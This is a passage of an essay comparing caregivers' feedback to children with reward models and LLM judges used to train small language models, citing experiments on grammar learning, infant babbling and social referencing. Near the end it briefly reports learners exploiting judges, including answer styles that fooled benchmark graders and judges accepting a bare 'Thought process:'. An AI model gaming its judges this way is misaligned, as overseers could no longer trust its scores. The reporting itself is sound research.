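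Even a reliable "what?" applies to the whole utterance and doesn't show which part was wrong. *Interactive Language Learning by Robots* (2012) dealt with the same problem for praise. When a human teacher said something like "well done" to a robot called DeeChee, the program had to estimate which syllable of the robot's last babble had earned the praise. It used a rule of thumb based on how often and how recently the teacher had used each syllable, and on the type of syllable.

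Transcripts alone can't show whether these reactions help. A parent who often asks for clarification may also talk more or listen more closely, and either habit could improve the child's grammar. To separate the effects, researchers would have to control which reactions a child received for years, which would be impractical and unethical, but they can control the reactions a language model receives.

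### A reward model of "what?"

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) first trained language models on speech addressed to children. At this stage a model only learns to predict the next word, so it gets many examples of what adults say but no negative evidence.

They then trained a second model on children's utterances from real conversations, each labeled with whether the caregiver had responded by asking for clarification. This model stands in for a caregiver by predicting whether one would ask "what?" in response to a new utterance. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the language models for utterances unlikely to provoke that question.

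The models trained this way produced more grammatical utterances than models trained on speech alone, but did no better on standard grammar tests. These tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". A language model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, covers many such contrasts, and Zorro is a smaller version restricted to words that occur in CHILDES. Nikolaus and Fourtassi showed that other types of feedback could in principle raise the scores, but did not show whether caregivers provide them.

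### Four kinds of reaction

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained reward models on four kinds of caregiver reaction and used each model separately to train copies of the same learner.

The first kind, communicative feedback, consists of requests for clarification and acknowledgments such as "okay" and "yeah". Semantic contingency is how closely the reply keeps to the child's topic and meaning. Structural alignment is how much the caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern, perhaps with different words. Affective feedback is the warmth of the reply, as in "that's amazing!".

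Liu and colleagues labelled these reactions automatically throughout the transcripts. One classifier recognised requests for clarification, and a set of rules found acknowledgments by looking for common words and repetitions. Another classifier estimated how approving and warm the adult's words were. For semantic contingency, a language model turned the utterance and the reply into lists of numbers representing their meanings, and the label was the similarity between the lists, from 0 to 1.

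To compute the label for structural alignment, a program marks the type of each word and lists the neighbouring pairs of types in each sentence. The label is the number of pairs that the child's and the caregiver's sentences share, divided by the number of pairs in the sentence that has more. If a child says "he is a lion", the pairs are pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. The reply "yes he is a lion" has those three pairs and one more, so the label is 3/4. If the child says "he a lion" and gets the same reply, the only shared pair is article–noun, so the ungrammatical sentence gets a label of 1/4.

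Each reward model then learned to predict its numerical label from the child's utterance alone, without the preceding conversation or the child's age. It was trained by minimising squared error, not from comparisons between utterances like those that judges make between chatbot answers.

The learner was a very small language model similar to OpenAI's early GPT-2, with two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. Liu and colleagues pretrained it on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregivers' speech, excluding the children's speech. They then trained it against one of the reward models for up to 6,000 steps of 1,024 utterances each, so a full run would use about 6 million reactions. A typical run took around six hours on one graphics processor.

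People can't respond at nearly that rate. In *Learning to Pronounce First Words in Three Languages* (2014), eight adults played caregiver to Elija, a simulated infant, and each responded in person to sounds it made from a repertoire of 927 vocal tract movements.

The reward models were neither updated nor checked during training. A penalty kept each learner near its pretrained behaviour, and the researchers gave a reward of −1 to any utterance that was shorter than three words or did not end within twenty. They repeated the training from three pretraining starts and three fine-tuning starts, and sampled the output three times, taking up to 10,000 utterances each time. They scored the samples with ChildCG, a classifier that Nikolaus, Fourtassi and others had previously trained on human judgments of whether children's utterances were grammatical in context.

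The table gives the estimated change in the probability that an utterance is grammatical, compared with the same learner after pretraining alone. The estimates are adjusted for utterance length and the number of invented words.

| Reaction the learner was rewarded for | 1 million words of pretraining | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| Communicative feedback, both parts | +0.033 | +0.024 |
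| Clarification requests only | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgments only | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

The two estimates for acknowledgments are too small to distinguish from zero, and the +0.024 for communicative feedback is marginally significant. The other estimates are statistically significant. With 100,000 words of pretraining, the learners produced so many non-words that the comparisons were unreliable. A standard grammar-correction program gave broadly the same results as ChildCG.

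Structural alignment made about eight more utterances per hundred grammatical at the middle scale, and six more at the largest. Liu and colleagues suggest that caregivers, as competent speakers, reuse more of a child's sentence when it is well formed, and so reinforce good grammar without meaning to teach it. The lion example suggests a second reason. Adults mostly speak grammatically, so a score for overlap with an adult's sentence pattern partly measures resemblance to adult grammar. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the reply being a sample of correct English, whatever the caregiver was reacting to.

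### Better sentences without better test scores

None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the learners' scores on BLiMP or Zorro. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same for clarification requests.

One explanation is that a learner can make its own speech more grammatical by sticking to constructions it already handles well. Liu and colleagues print four correct sentences from the learners trained on structural alignment, including "he is a turtle" and "you are a good boy", and all four use a form of "to be". A learner could produce more sentences like these without learning anything new about, for example, how a verb agrees with a distant subject. The minimal-pair tests would detect the difference because the learner doesn't choose the sentences in them.

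The tests may also miss improvements in the learner's speech. According to Fourtassi, at least 40% of young children's errors leave out an obligatory element, like the missing subject in "Need some milk", and neither BLiMP nor Zorro targets that kind of error. A reward acts on the mistakes a learner actually makes, so the learner might stop dropping subjects without any change in its test scores. Liu and colleagues think it is too early to choose between these explanations, and propose building new tests from the errors that children and models produce.

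To check whether their method could raise the scores at all, they trained one more reward model, which judged whether a sentence was grammatical instead of predicting a caregiver's reaction. Learners trained with it improved both in their own speech and on the tests. The learner and the training method were the same as before, so neither can explain why the caregiver-trained rewards failed. Narrower output can't fully explain the failure either, since these learners improved despite having some of the least varied output of all. Caregivers' reactions probably carry too little of the information that the tests require.

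That inference needs care, because Liu and colleagues trained the direct reward model on the sentence pairs from BLiMP and Zorro, which they also used to test the learners. Their success shows that a reward can improve this small learner's scores, but not that any realistic feedback could. Information about grammar could also be lost before it reaches the learner. The caregiver reacts to the child, a program turns the words of that reaction into a number, and a small network predicts the number from the child's sentence alone. Any of these stages could lose information, so the caregivers may have given the children more than the reward models passed on.

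### How a stand-in can reward the mistake

Semantic contingency did the most harm. Liu and colleagues had expected it to help, because a caregiver who understands a sentence can respond to its meaning, and well-formed sentences should be easier to understand.

They conjecture that the reward model did not distinguish between two kinds of reply. When a child says "he a lion", a caregiver may rephrase it as "yes, he is a lion", which corrects the grammar but keeps the meaning, so the semantic label is high. When the child says "he is a lion", there is nothing to correct, and the caregiver may continue the conversation with "where does he live?", which is less similar in meaning and so gets a lower label. If caregivers often behave this way, the highest labels go to sentences that needed correcting. A child may well learn from the difference between the two versions, but the reward model outputs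 only a high score for the ungrammatical one.

The caregiver in this example stayed on topic because of an error, as a good teacher might, but the label treats staying on topic as a sign of success. The learners' output is at least consistent with the conjecture, since the ungrammatical samples from this condition include "he a lion" and "a big flower red".

Another possible explanation is that a learner rewarded for matching meanings might drop small words such as "is" and "a". Most of a sentence's meaning is in its content words, such as "lion" and "flower", so leaving out the small words hardly affects how well the sentence matches a reply. The learners in this condition did use more content words than before. To separate the explanations, researchers could remove the rephrasings from the transcripts, retrain the reward model and see whether the harm disappears. Liu and colleagues leave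 the problem to future work.

Structural alignment is partly protected from this confusion, because a repair usually changes the sentence pattern. But "He a lion" still scores 1/4 when the caregiver repairs it, and a correct sentence may score zero when the caregiver changes the subject. The reward helped overall, so caregivers in these conversations presumably echoed good sentences often enough to outweigh such cases.

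Affective feedback, the closest of the four to praise, also made the learners less grammatical. One ungrammatical sample is "want mama do it?". Their utterances also got longer, which gives more opportunities for error, but the estimates already allow for length, so this shouldn't account for the whole drop. A parent's delight at such a request may have nothing to do with its grammar. Liu and colleagues suggest that warmth encourages children to vocalise more, which could help them learn the sounds of the language. Semantic contingency may help with vocabulary, since its learners used a wider range of words than those trained on the other caregiver reactions.

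All four reward models were trained on the same conversations, but they led the learner to behave in different ways. An engineer who wants a stand-in for a caregiver has to decide which part of the caregiver's behaviour to count as approval, because the transcripts don't determine this.

### Language models in the caregiver's place

A reward model trained on CHILDES outputs only a number. Several groups have instead used a large language model as the stand-in, because it can converse in the role of the caregiver.

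Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro act as the parent of a small language model. The child model had 2.9 million parameters and was trained on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to infants up to a year old. In each 25-turn conversation, Gemini followed a scenario such as playing with a bin of textured objects. Gemini also rated how intelligible each of the child's utterances was, from 0 to 100, and the child model received this rating as its reward. A separate prompt for the ratings cast Gemini as a teacher so that it would mark less generously.

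The child model's ratings rose and its speech became more like that of real children, but its grasp of grammar did not improve. On a test with made-up words, where the right answer to "this is a wug, there are two…" is "wugs", its score fell from 5 out of 11 to 4. Its internal grouping of words into nouns, verbs and so on matched the true categories no better than before.

The rise in intelligibility is hard to interpret because both the rewards and the final ratings came from Gemini. GPT-4's ratings of 125 utterances correlated with Gemini's at 0.57, which is only moderate agreement. The greater resemblance to children's speech is better evidence, since Xu and colleagues measured it against recordings of real children and did not use it as a reward.

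Stöpler and colleagues (2025) replaced the rating with a task. According to *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025), the child model summarised a passage and earned a reward if a caregiver model correctly answered a question using only the summary. This is a more natural measure of being understood than a score out of 100. It changed how the child model wrote, but performance on language tests again stayed the same.

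Padovani and colleagues tried four rewards of their own on a 135-million-parameter learner trained on 10 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers. A larger language model, playing a "good, communicative baby" rather than a caregiver, answered the same parental remark as the learner. The first two rewards measured how closely the learner's answer matched the larger model's in wording or meaning. For the third, another language model rated the learner's answer from 0 to 5. The fourth depended on whether the larger model assigned the learner's answer a higher probability than ten of its own.

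They also used direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a reward model. In one version, the preferred answer was a real child's reply to the parent, and in the other it came from the larger language model. In both, the rejected answer was an unrelated remark by a child. The first column below shows how often each learner gave a child's real reply a higher probability than a random one of the same length.

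| Training after the dialogue stage | Real reply over random reply | Zorro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| Reward for shared words | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| Reward for shared meaning | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Reward from a model's rating | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| Reward for probability | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Preference for real children's replies | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Preference for generated replies | 64.9% | 62.7% |

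All four rewards made the learner slightly worse at recognising real replies. With the probability reward, the learner's answers came to rank above about eight of the larger model's ten, so it scored well on the reward without getting better at dialogue. The rating model almost never gave a 0 or a 5, so its ratings gave the learner little information about which answers were good, and they eventually fell during training. Padovani and colleagues call the work a pilot study and did not tune the training settings extensively, so better-tuned versions might do less harm.

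Real replies worked much better than generated ones. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the test used held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. Still, the generated replies were meant to serve the same purpose and added almost nothing.

Liu and Fourtassi's benchmark suggests why a language model might make a poor substitute for a real caregiver. They took 40 CHILDES conversations with children aged two to five and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to play either the child or the caregiver. The models were fairly close to real caregivers in word choice and sentence length, especially after seeing three example exchanges. They were much less accurate in how one turn related to the next. In every condition, their replies stayed closer in meaning to the child's words than real caregivers' replies did, and varied less over a conversation.

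The sample conversations show this excess. When GPT-4o plays both sides, the child mentions a banana and the parent keeps saying enthusiastically that they will peel it. The real parent in the CHILDES sample is playing catch, says things like "okay almost", and tells the child how to hold their hands. Liu and Fourtassi acknowledge that two language models talking to each other may amplify each other's quirks, but the excess also appeared when the models answered real children.

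This matters for training because a simulated parent that builds on everything the child says with equal enthusiasm provides no evidence about which sentences were good. The excess is also in semantic similarity, the signal that most reduced grammaticality when Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi rewarded it. Nobody has yet shown that a simulated parent would also reduce grammaticality, since the two studies used different methods.

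A simulated caregiver could give corrections as well as scores. In *Modeling Language Learning in Corrective Feedback Interactions*, Castro-Garcia and Kordjamshidi (2025) set up a teacher model that answers a learner's mistakes with corrected versions. A correction shows what the learner should have said and where the error is, which a single score does not. It also avoids the rephrasing problem, provided the learner can use the corrected sentence itself and not only a score computed from it.

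Real caregivers also change their reactions as the child grows. In *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning*, Bala, Heim and colleagues (2026) found that the frequency and complexity of caregivers' help with learning to ask and answer questions changed as children developed. A parent might accept "Need some milk" from a two-year-old but query it from a four-year-old. The reward models of Liu and colleagues would score the sentence the same in both cases, because they were trained on utterances without the child's age and then kept fixed.

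### Missing from the transcript

These stand-ins work with text, and much of a caregiver's reaction isn't in the words. *Models of human learning should capture the complexity of natural communication* argues that children learn from social interactions with many kinds of cue that unfold over different timescales. The word "what?" looks the same in a transcript whether the parent sounds puzzled, amused or alarmed. A parent can also show understanding by silently looking where the child is pointing, but a program that reads only the next line of text can't detect that.

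The setting matters in the same way. "Want that" is clear when the child is reaching for a cup, but not when the parent is in another room. If the parent asks "what?", the child may have mispronounced a word or used one that doesn't fit the object in view, even though the grammar is fine. Liu and colleagues point out that leaving all this out makes the learner's problem easier than a child's in one way, because there are fewer possible faults to consider, but harder in another, because it removes the looks, gestures and tones of voice that help a child work out which fault it was.

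None of the four kinds of feedback in the 2026 experiment includes how soon the caregiver answered, either. Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022), in *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, found evidence that caregivers' timely responses, as well as their requests for clarification, help young children speak intelligibly.

Finally, parents' reactions depend partly on their history with the child. A mother may know that her son says "moo" for milk, that he got the sentence right yesterday, or that he is repeating a joke from breakfast. A reward model trained on pooled transcripts from many families lacks this history, so it predicts how caregivers in general tend to respond to a string of words, regardless of which child said them.

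## What caregivers do that a score leaves out

Researchers can't tell from transcripts which parts of caregiving help a child, because the parts occur together. In short experiments with infants, they can change one part at a time and try to keep the rest the same. The results give them a rough picture of what caregivers provide, which they can compare with what a stand-in provides.

### A smile at the right moment

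*Social interaction shapes babbling* (Goldstein, King and West, 2003) tested whether the timing of a mother's reactions affects how her eight-month-old babbles. According to the news site KSL, 30 mothers and their babies spent two half-hour sessions in a playroom, the first to get used to the room. In the second, the mothers played normally for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half of them smiled at their baby, moved closer and touched the baby as soon as it made a sound. The other half did the same things on a schedule taken from a baby in the first group, so their reactions were unrelated to their own baby's sounds.

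The babies whose mothers responded when they babbled began to make more complex and mature sounds, and kept making them after the ten minutes ended. The other babies did not, although they got the same smiles and touches. The mothers' reactions contained no speech, so the babies can't have improved by copying. *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), a follow-up with babies of nine and a half months, found that they picked up the sound patterns of their mother's speech when she spoke in response to their babbling.

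Reinforcement learning would predict the first result, because a learner rewarded on another learner's schedule gets as much reward, on average, for silence as for babbling. A stand-in should be good at timing because it can score every act almost at once, whereas parents respond to only 50% to 60% of babbles, according to *Timely responses—even from a car—drive babies' learning* (Dean, 2024).

Dean describes an experiment in which more than 60 babies aged seven and eight months played with either a remote-controlled car or a stranger. For some babies, the car rolled forward and made a vowel sound when they babbled. For others, it did so on an unrelated schedule. When the partner went still after ten minutes, babies in every group became more vocal, but those with the responsive car babbled most and directed most of their attention at it. They had come to expect a machine with no human features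 to answer them. Michael Goldstein, who led the research, doubted that the same would happen with two-year-olds.

The car experiment measured what the babies expected, but good timing has other effects. Suárez-Rivera and Lockman propose that a timely response helps an infant learn in five ways: it builds on what the infant is already attending to, combines several senses, keeps the infant engaged, links events in memory and teaches how conversation works. A well-timed score reinforces the act, but it doesn't show the child an object and name it while the child is looking.

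Infants also seem to use responsiveness to judge what kind of thing they are dealing with. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* recounts an early experiment in which two-month-olds could move a toy above their crib by moving their heads. They moved their heads more, and they also cooed and smiled at the toy. Infants whose toy moved independently of them did neither.

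Greater engagement doesn't always lead to more learning. In *Influence of behavioural contingency on developmental song learning in young zebra finches* (2026), a robot bird taught young males to sing. Birds whose robot answered their calls spent more time near it than the others did, but they imitated its song only slightly better, a difference that was not statistically significant. In people, the best evidence outside the laboratory comes from a trial that trained parents of one-year-olds to notice what interested their child and talk about it. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* reports that vocabulary then grew faster among infants from poorer families, but the trial's follow-up found that the advantage had disappeared by age two.

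### Mandarin from a person and from a screen

A recording can reproduce a caregiver's words and face without the caregiver being present. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, used recordings to test whether infants need a live person to learn the sounds of a language. Between six and twelve months, infants become much worse at telling apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. Kuhl and colleagues tried to reverse that decline in nine-month-old Americans who had heard only English at home.

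The infants came to the laboratory twelve times over four weeks. In each 25-minute session, a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with toys, making frequent eye contact and using their names. A control group had the same sessions in English. Two more groups got the Mandarin sessions as professionally made recordings, one with picture and sound and the other with sound only. Afterwards, each infant heard a repeated Mandarin syllable and could earn a look at a mechanical toy by turning their head when the consonant changed. Guessing would score 50%.

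| Group | Infants who finished | Average attention (1 to 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 of 16 | 3.53 | 65.7% correct |
| Live English | 11 of 16 | 3.59 | 56.7% correct |
| Mandarin, picture and sound | 15 of 16 | 2.79 | no better than the English group |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 of 16 | 1.48 | no better than the English group |

After five hours with a live speaker, the infants' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of infants raised in Taiwan. The recordings produced no measurable learning, even though they contained about 50,000 syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions. Attention may explain part of the difference, since infants watched the live speakers more closely. But infants who watched video recordings also paid more attention than those who heard only the audio, and they learned no more.

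The groups were small, and more infants dropped out of the live sessions than the recorded ones. If the infants who left were the restless ones, those who remained in the live groups may have been better learners from the start. That would not explain the gap between the two live groups, which lost similar numbers of infants.

Kuhl's live speakers were both present and responsive, so the experiment can't show which mattered. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) tested the two factors separately with 176 toddlers aged about 24 and 30 months. A woman looked into an opaque bucket and called the toy inside it a "modi" while another toy lay in plain view, so the children had to work out which toy she meant. She was either in the room or on a screen, and she either responded to the child or followed a script. Both age groups learned the word when she was present and responsive,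 and the older children also learned it when she was present and followed the script. Neither group learned it from the screen, even when she used the child's name and waited for the child's attention over a live link.

In other studies, a screen was sometimes enough. Troseth and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which 24-month-olds followed a woman's directions over live video about as well as in person, after five minutes of conversation and games with her. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites studies in which infants regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race by watching daily videos, or foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD. Kuhl's own group later let infants play Mandarin clips by touching a screen. Brain recordings suggested that infants who did this in pairs learned more than those who did it alone, apparently because they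 had company, even though the other baby spoke no Mandarin.

Machines may not share infants' difficulty with learning from recordings. Speech recognition programs learn to distinguish Mandarin consonants from recordings alone, although they use far more than five hours of speech. If a live person helps infants learn mainly by holding their attention, a program that processes every second of a recording doesn't need one. Kuhl's result is therefore weak evidence against letting a machine learn from videos, and a stand-in's lack of physical presence may matter less than other things it lacks.

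### A mother's face at the edge of a drop

Caregivers also tell children about the world before they act. Sorce, Emde and colleagues (1985), in *Maternal Emotional Signaling*, studied this with a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface that appears to drop away beneath the glass. They set the apparent drop at about 30 centimetres, shallow enough that one-year-olds were unsure what to do and often looked at their mother, who stood at the far side with an attractive toy. Each mother held one facial expression. Among infants who looked at her, these numbers crossed:

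| Mother's expression | Infants who crossed |
|---|---|
| Joy | 14 of 19 |
| Interest | 11 of 15 |
| Sadness | 6 of 18 |
| Anger | 2 of 18 |
| Fear | 0 of 17 |

When there was no apparent drop, few infants looked at their mother, and those who saw a fearful face hesitated but crossed anyway. The infants seemed to use her expression to judge whether the drop was safe, since a fearful face alone didn't stop them from crossing.

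*Is visual reference necessary?* (Vaish and Striano, 2004) found that one-year-olds crossed a visual cliff faster with their mother's voice alone than with her face alone. In *When infants take mothers' advice* (Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph and colleagues, 2008), mothers encouraged or discouraged 18-month-olds at the top of slopes. The toddlers ignored the advice on slopes that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous and followed it on borderline ones, where their own information was insufficient. An active learning program similarly sends people the cases on which its predictors disagree.

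A reward normally arrives after an act, which is too late to keep an infant from falling. A learner can partly avoid this by using the reward model to score actions before taking them, as a TAMER learner does with its model of the trainer, and treating a low score as a warning. But the score can reflect a drop only if the drop is among the model's inputs and resembles something people have judged. A mother can see the whole room, so she can warn her child about a drop the child hasn't noticed.

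A score also fails to separate "This will hurt you," which is about the drop and remains true when the mother leaves, from "I don't want you to do that," which is about the mother. A child needs to tell these messages apart. The cliff experiment can't show whether one-year-olds do, since fear and anger both stopped nearly all of them. Once children understand speech, a caregiver can explain the difference.

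### When helping earns a prize

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*, studied how rewards affect children who would have helped without them. An adult dropped things and couldn't reach them, and the toddlers handed them back. Some toddlers then got a small cube that worked a toy they liked, some got praise, and some got no reaction. After each child had helped several times, the adult kept dropping things but stopped giving any rewards.

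The toddlers who had got no reaction still helped about nine times in ten, compared with about four times in five for those who had been praised and only about half the time for those who had been given cubes as a reward. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. The usual interpretation is that a child who has been rewarded for helping comes to treat helping as a way to earn the reward, and loses interest when the rewards stop.

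Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found a similar effect in *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds*. Researchers have long disputed the effect in older children and adults. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments and concluded that expected material rewards reduce people's interest in a task, while Judy Cameron and David Pierce argued from much of the same literature that rewards do harm only when given in particular ways. Encouragement can also get very young children to start helping. In *Explicit scaffolding increases simple helping in younger infants* (2017), Audun Dahl and colleagues found that encouragement and praise made infants just over a year old help more.

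A reward model fitted to approval would give helping a high score whether cubes or praise followed it. The toddlers reacted differently to the two, but only after the rewards had stopped, so an engineer who measured behaviour only during training would have missed the difference.

This experiment applies less readily to machines than the one on timing. The cube weakened a motive that the toddlers already had. A learner that begins with random behaviour has no such motive, and only the reward in its algorithm makes one act better than another. A pretrained language model is more like the toddlers, because it gives helpful answers before anyone rewards it.

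### Lessons about things in general

Suppose a father holds up a mushroom, catches his daughter's eye, says her name and makes a disgusted face. She could learn that he dislikes this mushroom, or that mushrooms of this kind are nasty. Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, argue that the eye contact and the name make her more likely to draw the second conclusion. On their theory, infants take such signals to mean that someone is teaching them, and expect the lesson to be general knowledge that other people share.

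*Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013) tested how 18-month-olds interpret an adult's reactions to objects. A woman looked at one object with pleasure and another with disgust. Before doing this, she greeted some of the children and made eye contact with them. A different woman then came in and asked for one of the objects. The children who had been greeted tended to give her the object the first woman liked, as if it were the better one. Children who had only watched tended to give that object when the first woman herself made the request, which suggests they had learned about her personal taste.

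Not all of the evidence for the theory has held up. In a 2008 experiment, nine-month-olds seemed to remember an object's identity when an adult pointed it out to them, but its position when the adult merely reached for it. Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019) failed twice to reproduce this. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after the adult had shivered, which is noticeable but isn't an invitation to learn. The signals may work largely by attracting attention.

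Whatever the mechanism, the father needed only one mushroom to teach both the lesson and how widely it applies. A score doesn't include that second part. If a reward model gives −1 when the learner picks up a mushroom, the learner's network determines whether the penalty carries over to other mushrooms, other brown objects or picking things up in general. Narrowing that down would take more examples.

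### The child's model of the caregiver

A stand-in is an engineer's model of a caregiver, and children build such models too. John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, called the child's version an internal working model in *Attachment and Loss*, whose first volume appeared in 1969. From repeated experience, a child learns whether its caregiver will come when needed, and also forms a view of itself as someone worth coming for. A child can explore farther from its mother when it expects her to help if something goes wrong.

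Simple versions of these expectations appear early. In an experiment described in Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation*, an adult played with a baby for a minute and then stopped responding for two minutes. Two-month-olds babbled as before, but five-month-olds babbled intensely and then gave up. The size of that burst predicted how much language the infants understood at 13 months. By twelve months, infants also carry expectations from one situation to another. Those whose parent had been responsive for a short time tended to look at the parent more afterwards and to play more with a new toy.

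Johnson, Dweck and Chen (2007), in *Evidence for Infants' Internal Working Models of Attachment*, looked for Bowlby's model more directly. They showed 21 infants a cartoon in which a large oval climbed a slope and left a small, crying one behind. The large oval then either returned or went on without it. Infants who were securely attached to their own mothers looked longer when the large oval did not return, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. Insecurely attached infants did not look longer. The sample was small, but the result suggests that infants apply what they have learned from one caregiver to others.

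Children evidently revise these early models when their experience changes, though attachment theorists once expected the models to last for life. Pinquart, Feußner and Ahnert (2013) pooled studies that measured attachment more than once and found a moderate correlation of 0.39 between the measurements, with no significant stability over more than 15 years.

A reinforcement learner also builds a model of whatever rewards it. Many algorithms train a second network to predict future reward, and its predictions improve during training. The learner can learn in great detail which behaviour scores well. But the reward model doesn't comfort the learner after a failure, or go away and come back, so the learner can't find out whether it is reliable in those ways.

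### Help that changes with the child

Caregivers also change what they do as the child learns. Bala and colleagues' 2026 study of questions and answers used transcripts of 46 children aged one to four. Linguists manually checked about 3,600 possible examples of caregivers' help and accepted roughly 1,000. The researchers then trained classifiers on these examples and applied them to the rest of the transcripts.

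Researchers on one project distinguished four kinds of help that caregivers give. Two respond to something the child has said: the caregiver affirms the child's attempt or reformulates it. The other two are demonstrations. In modelling, the adult speaks both parts, as when a father asks "What does the cow say?" and answers "Moo!" In exemplifying, the adult gives a similar demonstration after the child has spoken. *Caregiver modelling and feedback*, an earlier account from the same project, argues that many questions to young children are a way for adult and child to practise how questions and answers work, rather than requests for information.

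A reward model could learn to imitate affirmation, and perhaps to score a sentence lower if a caregiver would reformulate it. It could learn nothing from modelling, because the child hasn't done anything to score. The mix of the four behaviours also changed as the children grew. A reward model could follow these changes only if the engineer gave it the child's age or ability and trained it on enough children at each age or level.

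Knowing the learner's level may not be enough to teach it well. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) takes its title from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks a child can manage only with help. A large language model taught a small one trained on 100 million words, and its demonstrations made the small model's replies more grammatical and more closely connected to the conversation. Adapting the teacher's language to the learner added little. Simplifying the wording is only part of judging what a particular learner is ready for.

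### Judges that give reasons

Caregivers also give toddlers reasons. Zahn-Waxler, Radke-Yarrow and King (1979) asked mothers to record what happened whenever their toddler hurt someone or saw someone in distress. Toddlers whose mothers explained with feeling what had happened to the other child tried more often to make up for harm they had caused. The study only shows a correlation, and mothers may explain more to children who are already sympathetic. Still, a mother who says "you hurt Tom, he's crying" gives her child information about Tom that a low score would leave out.

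A language model can write such sentences. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic researchers had a chatbot criticise its own answers according to written principles and rewrite them, then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a language model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to those choices. The reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, itself writes principles suited to each question, uses them to criticise the answers and then gives scores. Combining several independent rounds made the scores more accurate.

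Judges of this kind are easier to adjust than an ordinary reward model. An engineer can put the learner's age and past mistakes in the judge's prompt, and can change the standard by editing a sentence. For the earlier example of "Need some milk", the engineer could write "Accept a missing subject from a two-year-old but query it from a four-year-old". The judge may apply this instruction badly, so somebody still has to check its decisions against the caregiver's.

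In the usual training method, though, the algorithm uses only the judge's final score, even if the judge has written a page on why an answer is unkind. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits of information, however much thought went into it, so Turing's objection to teaching by reward alone still applies.

Some recent methods do pass the written feedback on to the model. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested language models on problems they kept getting wrong after training on numerical rewards had stopped helping. The models solved about half of these problems when given a step-by-step critique of their attempt, and far fewer when told only that the answer was wrong. Training models on both their first attempts and their revisions then worked better than using numerical rewards alone.

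In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), Hübotter and colleagues used written feedback to identify which part of an answer was wrong. After an attempt, the model recomputes the probability of each word in its answer with the feedback included in its input, such as an error message from a program. Training then moves the original probabilities towards the new ones. If the error message points to line 12, most of the change is to the words in that line, whereas a single score would apply equally to every word in the answer. Models trained this way learned faster than models trained on pass-or-fail rewards.

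The evidence that both methods work comes mainly from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The evidence is less encouraging where the judge's opinion is the only standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which found that penalties failed to stop language models from exploiting a judge, also compared judges that reason in writing with judges that only give a score. Learners trained with the reasoning judges scored much higher with a stronger judge that had not trained them directly, but partly because they had found a style of answer that also fooled that judge and the language models that grade a popular public benchmark. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges would accept an answer that was only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:".

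The comparison with a caregiver then looks roughly like this:

| What a caregiver provides | Reward model that gives a score | Judge whose critique the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction tied to the act | Yes, faster than a person | Yes, though writing takes longer |
| Warning of a danger | A low score, if the danger is among its inputs | Can name the danger, with the same limit |
| A lesson about things in general | Only through many examples | Can state the scope, rightly or wrongly |
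| Reasons | No | Yes, but they are the judge's reasons |
| Standards that change with the child | After retraining, or if the child's level is an input | After someone edits the instructions |
| Someone the child can rely on | No | Nobody has tested this |

The entry on reasons matters most for a family that wants a model to stand in for them in particular. A mother who tells her son why Tom is crying knows Tom, saw the push and has her own view of how much it matters. A language model would probably write something similar, drawing on what millions of people have written about pushing. Its explanation could differ from hers even if it is sensible, and a check-in that only compares scores would not reveal the difference.

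### How far infants resemble artificial learners

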